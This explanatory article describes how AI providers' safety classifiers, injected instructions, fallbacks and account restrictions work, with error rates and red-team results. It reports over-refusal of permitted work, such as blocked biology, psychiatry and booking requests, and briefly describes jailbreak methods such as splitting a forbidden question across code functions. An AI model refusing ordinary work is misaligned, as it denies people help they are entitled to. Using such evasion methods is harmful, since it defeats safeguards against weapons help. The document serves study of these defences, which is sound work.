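# Safety classifiers and injected warnings in deployed language models: what they change and what developers are told

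## What stands between a request and the model's answer

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run such models in data centres and sell access to them. They also run other software that reads the requests and answers. This software can stop an exchange, insert instructions into it, send it to a different model or make the answer worse. The companies use it mainly to keep people from getting help with weapons, hacking and other serious harm. It also stops harmless work, and the companies have not always told the people affected. Public disputes arose in 2025 and 2026 over how often the software errs and how much the companies should tell customers about it.

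The provider is the company that runs the model. A developer is a person or firm that builds a product on the provider's model through its API, the programming interface that carries requests from the developer's software to the model. The user is the person who types into the finished product. A provider's own products, such as ChatGPT, have no outside developer.

### From the developer's program to the model and back

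Suppose a firm sells a code-review assistant, and a user pastes in a login routine and asks whether an attacker could get past it. The firm's program combines the question with the earlier conversation and a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), specifies a model, and sends it all to the provider.

The provider can first screen the input with a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, and several can run at once. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that using a model about as capable as the main one to monitor every exchange could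 double the cost. Their team at Google DeepMind instead uses probes, tiny classifiers that read the internal numerical states the main model already computes.

Checks can also run in sequence, starting with those that need less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe scores every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

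Next, the provider can add an injected reminder, which is text inserted into the conversation, unseen by the user, to change how the model answers. For example, if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, a practice it calls response steering.

The firm's program named a model, but the provider's servers determine which one runs. A fallback is when another model, usually a less capable one, answers a flagged request. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can request fallbacks in advance. After a fallback, later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the substitute model for about an hour.

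Most products display the answer while the model is still writing it, so the provider has to trade speed against certainty that the text is safe. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until it has been scanned, which adds delay. In asynchronous mode, it sends the text while the scan runs. OpenAI can hold back the whole answer when it considers a user suspicious, and its *Safety checks* page advises developers to show a loading spinner during the wait. Anthropic's newer classifiers score the answer in batches of tokens, reading each batch together with the request.

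Attackers have learned to get around checks on the input alone, though such checks would be simpler. Cunningham and colleagues describe people who split a forbidden question across the functions of a code file and told the model to piece it together. An input classifier could mistake the file for ordinary programming. The attack often became detectable only once the model had begun to respond.

Finally, the provider can act against the account, where it has more time to decide. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually past seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. One customer's requests could therefore make the code-review firm lose access for all its customers. OpenAI recommends that developers send a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so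 that it can block one user instead of the whole organisation. However, OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

Account history can also affect the first check. In an earlier version of its help pages, OpenAI said that if its systems rated many of an account's recent requests about hacking or biology as potentially risky, every request from that account could get extra checks, whatever the subject. The answer to the login question might then arrive slowly because of what the same account asked last week.

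### Five responses, seen from outside

| Response | What the provider does | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Withholds the answer or cuts it off partway | An error or a special code, often with a category |
| Inject | Adds instructions to the prompt | An ordinary answer, perhaps an oddly cautious one |
| Fall back | Has another model answer | The other model's name, if the provider reports it |
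| Weaken | Lets the answer through but lowers its quality on purpose | An ordinary-looking answer that is worse than it should be |
| Restrict the account | Adds checks, suspends access or ends it | Delays, repeated errors, usually an email |

Blocks are the easiest to notice, although providers signal them differently. Microsoft's Azure service returns either an error or an answer that gives "content_filter" as its reason for ending. OpenAI returns an error with the code "cyber_policy" for suspected hacking, and its *Cybersecurity checks* warns that for some customers the error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. Anthropic now names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and usually adds a sentence of explanation. The September 2025 version of its developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, showed only a code and left developers to write their own message.

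When a request falls back to another model, the developer depends on the provider to report it. Anthropic's API identifies the model that wrote the answer and marks the point where one model took over from another. Without those fields, the developer would have to judge from the style and quality of the text.

Injection and weakening are even harder to detect, because the answer looks like any successful one. Anthropic describes response steering without mentioning any signal to the developer. A suspicious developer could run the same prompt many times and compare the answers, but a model's answers vary between runs anyway, and a bug in the developer's own prompt would lead to similar complaints from users. A change to the request, the model or the answer is a hidden intervention if neither the developer nor the user learns of it when it happens. An unreported fallback also counts.

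### Classifier blocks and model refusals

The model can also decline a request in its own words, which is called a model refusal. This differs from a classifier block, in which a separate system stops the answer. The terms are easy to confuse because Anthropic's API labels a block "refusal", while Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* calls it a classifier block.

Products differ in whether most refusals come from the model or from the system around it. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 requests designed to draw out harmful content and sorted the refusals by origin. GPT-5 refused far more often overall, and on tasks that called for a text answer, most of its refusals came from the model. Most of Gemini's refusals came from the surrounding system, as an error message or no output.

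Developers can easily mistake a model's own refusal for a block by a content filter. In August 2025 a developer on Azure reported that he had switched off the content filters and was still getting "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replied that the refusal likely came from the model itself, which the filter settings do not control.

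When the model refuses a request, the code-review firm's program receives text and displays it. The user can reply that the code is her own and may well get her answer. When a classifier blocks the exchange, the program may receive nothing, or half a reply. Anthropic sends such a block under status 200, the web's ordinary code for success, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. In a batch of queued requests, the blocked item comes back as "succeeded". A program that doesn't check the stop code could show the user a blank screen or save half a patch as if it were complete. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output.

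Disputing a classifier's refusal in the same conversation rarely helps, because the turn that triggered it stays in the history. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase that turn, or clear the history, and suggests retrying on another model.

That advice does not apply to every block. OpenAI separately reviews the reasoning and actions of agents (models that carry out tasks through other software) after the fact. When this review stops a conversation, the developer gets a distinct error code, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry automatically. By then, the agent may already have deleted or sent something. Software that handles every missing answer the same way will therefore mishandle at least one of these cases.

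Training a model to refuse harmful requests is unreliable in both directions. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of the harmless prompts on one benchmark; DeepSeek-R1-7B refused almost none, but gave unsafe answers to nearly 30% of the harmful ones. An outside classifier gives the provider a second defence when the model fails to refuse. The provider can also retrain a classifier quickly without changing the model, which every customer's product depends on. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they put first one classifier system and then a cheaper successor in front of the same model, Claude Opus 4. Expert testers still found ways past the successor, though with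 substantial effort and automated tools.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold between them

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Some false positives are baffling. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, a developer reports that the filter blocked a French instruction, with "Sexual (medium)" as the stated reason. The instruction told a chatbot to ask users whether they preferred formal or informal address.

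Most errors come from the trade-off in setting a classifier's threshold. A classifier typically produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering it lets fewer attacks through but stops more innocent requests. No threshold for a given classifier minimizes both kinds of error, so the provider has to decide which kind matters more. Some providers deliberately set the threshold low, blocking some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin.

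Kramár and colleagues published the weights they used to set the threshold for a filter on hacking requests to Gemini. They gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They reason that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never run into the filter, while an occasional mistake about a security question is acceptable.

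The results reflect those priorities. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short, plain attack requests and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. The 6.7% probably overstates the rate a working security team would see, because experts chose those questions for their resemblance to attacks. Still, the code-review firm's customers ask this sort of question, so under this weighting they bear the consequences of the probe's errors.

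A strict limit on false alarms can make a safety classifier miss much of the unsafe material. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), deployed classifiers often need a false positive rate below 1%. At a rate of 1%, one specially trained safety classifier caught 40% of the unsafe material, but only 13.8% when it reasoned step by step before judging.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will raise 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1.8% of its flags will be correct.

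In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

How often a classifier's flags are right depends heavily on the base rate, and overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict a model's misconduct, assumes a base rate of 8%. At that rate, the same classifier from the example would be right about 94% of the time when it flagged something. At 100 in a million, its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half its flags to be right.

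The filter can still be reasonable. It lets 99.5% of harmless requests through, and a provider might well accept 55 false alarms for each harmful request stopped if that request could help someone make a weapon. But a single flag is very weak evidence about the person who triggered it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

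Waiting for several flags before acting against an account helps less than one might expect, because the classifier's errors mostly aren't random. A security researcher whose harmless question resembles an attack will ask similar questions later, and the classifier is likely to flag those too.

The chance of a false block also grows over a session. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, a user who sends 50 of them has about a 4.9% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.999^50). A coding agent can send far more. At 500 requests the chance is about 39%, and one block partway through may be enough to spoil the job.

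False blocks are concentrated in certain applications, which this arithmetic ignores by treating each request as a separate draw. A tool for writing wedding speeches might run for months without a false block, while a tool for microbiologists might have several in an afternoon, even though both use the same provider and classifier, with the same published average.

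## Filters that developers can see and adjust: Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all document filters that developers can adjust, for example when a product keeps running into false blocks. These filters mostly cover hate, sex, violence and self-harm. The companies handle the most dangerous requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, largely through other checks that developers can't adjust.

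| | Azure content filter (Microsoft) | Gemini API safety settings (Google) | Moderation endpoint (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scale measures | Severity | Probability of harm | Confidence, from 0 to 1 |
| Default | Blocks medium and high severity | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | Runs only if the developer calls it |
| Who can do without it | Customers with Microsoft's approval | Any developer | Any developer |
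| Effect of a flag | An error or a cut-off answer | An error | None, unless the developer acts on it |

### Azure: on by default and hard to remove

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Azure's filter rates prompts and answers as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default it blocks anything rated medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can change the threshold to low or high, separately for each category and for prompts and answers. A developer can also choose a filter configuration for each request, so a firm could use the same model for a children's tutor and an editing tool for crime novelists, with different filtering for each.

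Some of Microsoft's severity definitions are broad. Medium violence includes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust, even when the text doesn't endorse these events. The default filter could block a history lesson, although the same page counts violent terms in educational and historical contexts as safe. Text about a person's wishes or experiences concerning suicide is rated medium for self-harm.

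That last definition is a problem for psychiatry. In November 2025 a developer whose product transcribes therapy sessions for licensed clinicians complained on Microsoft's support forum that the filter was blocking material the clinicians have to document. A patient's description of suicidal thoughts closely fits the medium definition. Raising the threshold to high would probably let much of this material through, but the high level includes suicide methods, which a clinician may need to ask about. The developer had already requested an exception. Support staff told him they had forwarded the request, but he saw no change.

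A customer needs Microsoft's approval to switch a category off or to receive ratings without any blocking. Only "managed customers" can apply, and according to Microsoft's instructions for its older portal, nobody can currently become one. The least strict setting available to a new customer is therefore to block only high-severity content. In the newer portal, ordinary customers can likewise override the controls for these four categories but not delete them.

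Azure's other filters are easier to turn off. Any customer can disable the ones that detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) and copyrighted text or code. In some cases, customers who disable them lose Microsoft's legal protection against copyright claims.

Microsoft's page that defines severity levels has the filter threshold labels backwards. It calls the low threshold the "least restrictive setting" and the high threshold the most restrictive, but by its own description a low threshold catches everything from low severity upwards. *Configure content filters* correctly calls the low threshold the strictest configuration. A developer who followed the wrong label to reduce false blocks would get more of them.

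When the filter stops a prompt, the developer's program receives an error. A shortened version of the example in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* looks like this:

```json
{"error": {"message": "The response was filtered",
           "param": "prompt",
           "code": "content_filter",
           "status": 400}}
```

The message refers to a response, although the filter acted on the prompt. If the filter stops the model's answer instead, the request succeeds with status 200, and `finish_reason` contains "content_filter". Microsoft charges for the prompt and for whatever the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

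When the filter is down or too slow, Azure delivers the answer unfiltered, again with status 200, and reports the failure in a separate field. Microsoft has prioritized keeping the service running over checking every answer. That seems defensible for a filter aimed mainly at offensive content, because most answers are harmless. But a children's app that never reads the failure field could show unfiltered text without its developer noticing.

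Loosening a filter doesn't prevent refusals that come from the model itself. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported that ordinary prompts about booking medical appointments and running a job portal kept getting "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request," even though he had set the violence and self-harm filters to their loosest level. In the 2025 complaint, the forum moderator Jha had attributed the same sentence to the model, which may also explain Mujtaba's refusals. If developers find neither an error nor a `finish_reason` of "content_filter", the refusal probably came from the model.

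### Gemini: off by default, with fixed protections underneath

Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories for the Gemini API: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Google rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The developer can choose to block content rated low or higher, content rated medium or higher, only content rated high, or nothing.

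A probability scale can give different results from Azure's severity scale. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," though many people would consider the second sentence more severe. A developer who blocks only high-probability content may therefore let through something very harmful because the classifier gave it a lower probability.

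Since Gemini 2.5, the adjustable filters have been off by default because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses. Google's earlier documentation gave a medium threshold as the default for some older models. Developers don't have to apply to leave the filters off. Google suggests that a video game maker, for example, might accept more dangerous content in its dialogue.

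Turning off every adjustable filter doesn't remove all blocking. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These protections apply to every prompt and answer, and developers can't change them.

A block by an adjustable filter produces an error like this one, with the end of the message left out:

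```json
{"error": {"code": "safety",
           "message": "Request blocked due to safety violations (harmful content). ..."}}
```

The code "safety" can refer to either the prompt or the answer, and the example doesn't identify the harm category. A developer can try the prompt in AI Studio, Google's testing site, which shows the category and the probability.

Google also sells Gemini through its cloud platform, which reports blocks differently. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the program receives an answer that has no text but includes the finish reason "SAFETY" and a set of scores. In Google's example, the filter gave a blocked answer a probability of 0.95 for dangerous content but a severity of only 0.43, which counts as medium. By default, the cloud service uses both scores to decide what to block, but if a developer sets the thresholds through the cloud console, the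 filter uses probability alone.

The scores would help developers choose a threshold, but Google restricts the option that returns them without blocking anything. Any developer can choose "off", but that removes the scores along with the blocking. Microsoft also requires approval for ratings without blocking. Without approval, a developer can pick the loosest threshold that still blocks and record the ratings of everything that gets through.

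Google's cloud platform doesn't always give a reason for rejecting a prompt. It may return the code "BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED" or "OTHER", and "OTHER" can also mean that the service doesn't support the prompt's language. Even then, the developer knows the prompt was blocked and can tell the user.

Google's documented filter thresholds apply to its API and developer tools, so people who use the consumer Gemini app can't learn from them which filter caused a refusal or how to loosen it.

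### OpenAI: scores without a block

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free classifier that a developer can call separately or request alongside a model's answer. It accepts text and images but not audio. Its 13 categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each category's score is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in it. The scores don't measure severity, although some categories, such as "violence/graphic", are defined partly by it.

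OpenAI's *Moderation* includes the result for a single frame from a war film. Reduced to its two highest scores, with the numbers rounded, it reads:

```json
{"flagged": true,
 "categories": {"violence": true, "violence/graphic": false},
 "category_scores": {"violence": 0.86, "violence/graphic": 0.38}}
```

OpenAI decides when a category is marked "true", but developers can ignore that label and set their own threshold on the scores. A film archive might accept a frame that a children's site might reject. The endpoint itself blocks nothing. If the developer requests scores with an answer, the model still writes the answer as usual, and the developer's program must then show it, withhold it or send it to a human reviewer.

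OpenAI advises developers not to act on the scores automatically. For instance, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb can be flagged because it mentions bombs. A program that blocked every flagged answer would hide the refusal and any safer suggestion that came with it.

Low scores can mislead as well. Seven of the 13 categories work only on text, including the one for sexual content involving minors. For an image submitted without text, the endpoint returns a score of 0 in those categories because it hasn't checked the image for them. A separate field lists which types of input each score is based on, and a developer who doesn't read it could easily mistake the 0 for a clean result.

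A developer can do without the endpoint by never calling it. OpenAI's own checks for hacking and biology requests still apply.

### Checking first or streaming first

Like AWS, Azure checks each chunk of a streamed answer before sending it, unless the developer chooses asynchronous mode. Microsoft estimates that its filters add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check. One check on the prompt and one on the answer would therefore add about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which few people would notice in a chat. For a coding agent that makes 500 requests one after another, the delay adds up to about 50 to 100 seconds.

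For asynchronous mode, Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or very roughly 150 to 200 English words. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts providing them. The copyright filter then stops the stream, but the service has already sent the roughly 990 characters that the filter's report covers.

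Microsoft tells developers who use asynchronous filtering to remove flagged text from the screen once the warning arrives. That may be good enough for an insult, but it is much less useful for working attack code, which the user can copy before it is removed, and it comes too late if another program has already acted on the text. Microsoft recommends asynchronous filtering for products such as internal development tools and writing assistants, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It also warns that its copyright cover might not extend to material that the filter flags late.

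OpenAI's moderation scores can leave users exposed to unchecked text for longer, because when a developer streams an answer, the scores arrive only after the model has finished writing. The developer can either hold back the entire answer and lose the benefit of streaming, or show all of it unchecked. AWS says that checking text before showing it is also more accurate on its service, which is another reason to check first.

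The default seems better for most products, since the delay is short and developers don't have to withdraw text that a user has already read. Asynchronous filtering makes the most sense where speed matters a lot and little harm would come from users briefly seeing the forbidden text.

### How often these filters err

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI explain their filter settings in detail but don't publish false positive or false negative rates alongside them. Kramár and colleagues measured such rates at Google DeepMind, but for a separate filter for hacking requests.

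OpenAI has released some accuracy figures for an earlier moderation model. Adding 69,000 synthetic training examples raised the model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where a perfect classifier would score 1. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both what share of flags are correct and how much harmful content the classifier catches, across all possible thresholds. Developers can't use these figures to work out the rate of false blocks at a particular threshold, for either that model or the current one.

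Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four main categories in eight languages, and warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in others. French is one of the eight, so lack of language support doesn't explain why the filter flagged the French question about formal and informal address.

Developers therefore have to test the filters on their own material, and a small test can make a filter look more accurate than it is. If a filter blocks none of 300 randomly chosen harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would block at least one request in about two in five sessions of 50 harmless requests.

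The results of such a test also stay valid longer for some filters than for others. On its cloud platform, Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released, so the results should hold until the developer changes models. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that custom thresholds may need recalibration. If a developer blocks everything with a violence score above 0.8, the same threshold could block more or less content after an upgrade.

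## Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests

Developers can't adjust the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic uses to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model the company sold under its stricter rules, which require these safeguards.

The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), someone without expertise would probably need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use. The classifiers aren't meant to block single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, although Anthropic acknowledged at launch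 that they might.

### From a list of rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. In their chemical weapons example, forbidden topics include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while permitted topics include naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers call the permitted list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

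A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and applying known jailbreaks, and a third model generates new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless text collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations. They then train a Claude model on the labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text.

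The training data comes from the list, so Anthropic can change what the classifier blocks by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining. It did this for a later model in August 2026, when it rewrote the biology rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

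### Scoring an unfinished answer

The first version used two classifiers. One read the request before the model began to answer, and the other read only the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely it was that the complete answer would be harmful:

*p*ₜ = P(the complete answer is harmful | its first *t* tokens)

If *p*ₜ rose above a threshold, the system stopped the answer there.

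Training such a classifier is awkward because the labels apply to whole answers, and many harmful answers begin harmlessly. If half the training answers with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, the best-fitting score for that opening is 0.5, even though the opening itself is harmless.

In use, a single high score is enough to end the answer, so what counts is the highest score so far, *m*ₜ = max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ). Training directly on *m*ₜ can be unstable, since the classifier then learns only from its highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it on a blend:

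(1 − *ω*)*p*ₜ + *ω* *m*ₜ

Anthropic raised *ω* from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so by the end the classifier was learning under the same rule later used to stop real answers.

### The results of early 2025

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it far too strict to sell. The researchers had prioritized resistance to attack and wanted to see whether people could get past the prototype.

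Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a firm that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. The testers tried to get answers to ten weapons-related questions, for up to $15,000 per report. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody submitted a report with answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One report seemed to succeed, but a software bug had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

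The researchers then built a more usable version from a smaller Claude model, with a longer permitted list and new thresholds. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Running the model with it took 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

These results come from different systems. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38% figure is for a version that covered only chemical weapons and that the team tested only with automated attacks. When the team applied the improved method to the broader list the human testers had faced, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

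In a later public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, and four of them got past on all eight. Each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it then deployed might be less robust than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives.

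### Judging the question and the answer together

Anthropic's testers found weaknesses that came from classifying requests and answers separately. For example, a classifier that sees only "Stir it for an hour, then filter" cannot tell whether "it" is cold-brew coffee or something dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the request. Testers then found serious breaks at about half the previous rate, but the filtering cost 50% more to run.

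To reduce computation, the team put a smaller classifier, about a third the size of the main one, in front of it. The smaller classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the main one. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the team could set the threshold very low. Together with newer models and better engineering, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

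The final system replaces this lower-compute classifier with a probe, which multiplies the main model's internal activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. In the researchers' example, which uses Google's openly available Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

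The probe would be of little use if one odd word could stop an answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time. They also changed how much each position counts. If *z*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*, the weight of that position in training is

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*)

where the sum runs over all positions and *τ*, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. This deals with the problem of harmless openings. A low score at the start of a harmful answer now carries almost no penalty, because its weight is tiny. A confident alarm in a harmless answer carries a heavy one.

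For exchanges that the probe escalates, the system combines the probe's score with that of the second classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination caught more attacks than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In testing, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in one sentence and give no figure.

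### The generations side by side

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost of the filter | Resistance in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved version in the 2025 paper | 0.38 points more than without it | 23.7% of the cost of running the model | 4.4% of automated attacks succeeded |
| Separate request and answer classifiers, later implementation | 0.073% | 100 (baseline) | 13 serious breaks in 695,000 attempts |
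| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The lower four rows come from Cunningham and colleagues, who report compute relative to the two separate classifiers. A serious break is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

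The clearest gain is in efficiency. In a post for general readers, Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 research version. Compared with the later implementation of the same two-classifier design, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses more than the two systems just before it, so Anthropic accepted somewhat more blocking in exchange for using much less compute and, probably, better resistance. Two sets of figures are in circulation because a conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gives 0.036% and a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, which match the version without the probe.

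Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. In the paper, the figure is the share of all queries that the system would have refused while running in the background, so it includes any correct refusals. The difference is probably small, because very few people ask for help with such weapons.

The evidence on resistance is weaker than the large number of attempts suggests, because testers found so few breaks. They found 14 in the separate classifiers and the final system combined. If the two were equally strong and those breaks fell at random across all the attempts, the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test rules for the later systems, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving testers practice questions with grading guides, which should have made breaks easier to find. The final system is therefore probably stronger,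 but the counts alone aren't enough to tell by how much.

Testers have found ways around every version in the table that they attacked. Some of these attacks make the model much less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse advice, but Cunningham and colleagues don't rely on this because the loss varied so much between attacks that someone could likely find one that reduces accuracy less.

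### The launch with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards in its policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy requires these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out, and it wanted practice with the safeguards before it clearly needed them.

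At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Their constitution distinguished between prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but were relevant to the threats Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic said false positives were inevitable but expected them to affect a narrow range of traffic. It offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted.

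That range was wider for biologists. Before the release, Anthropic ran candidate classifiers on two public sets of questions. They blocked 64.6% of the prompts or resulting answers in the set that tests weapons-related knowledge and 72.3% in the set that tests practical virology. Anthropic presented these figures as evidence of good coverage. But both sets excluded the most dangerous material, and a working virologist would probably see many of the same blocks as false alarms.

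A separate experiment gives a better idea of the burden. Anthropic tested how quickly it could repair a classifier after someone found a new jailbreak. It generated variations on known attacks and retrained on them, which took 30 to 40 minutes, plus one or two hours of testing. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These figures don't necessarily apply to the deployed classifier, and Anthropic thought that more harmless biology examples could undo the increase. Even so, a classifier of this type wrongly flagged about one in five advanced biology questions, while Anthropic was measuring refusals across all traffic in fractions of a percent.

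Anthropic expected the filters to fail sometimes, predicting that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. It planned to find such jailbreaks by offering rewards, monitoring forums and black markets, and using slower classifiers to review conversations afterwards. The filter's value therefore depends partly on how fast Anthropic can retrain it. In the experiment, the drawbacks of retraining fell on biologists.

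### What developers received

Starting with the Claude 4 models, a developer whose request met one of these classifiers got a response like this, shortened from Anthropic's documentation of September 2025:

```json
{"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Hello.."}],
 "stop_reason": "refusal"}
```

Anthropic charged for any text the model had written before the block. It also provided a test phrase that always triggered a refusal, so developers could check how their programs handled one.

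The documentation added to the confusion between blocks and model refusals. In an October 2025 guide, Anthropic explained the signal as Claude refusing "due to safety concerns". A developer who took this literally might have spent time rewording the system prompt to make the model more cooperative. Anthropic also suggested in the guide that developers who often saw refusals with Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try Sonnet 4, an earlier model with "different usage restrictions".

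Claude Sonnet 4.5 had brought the filters to many more developers in September 2025, by which time they covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic warned that the classifiers might flag normal content and reported that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the system and by half since May. Those ratios fit the later paper well, since a tenth of 0.38% is 0.038% and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%.

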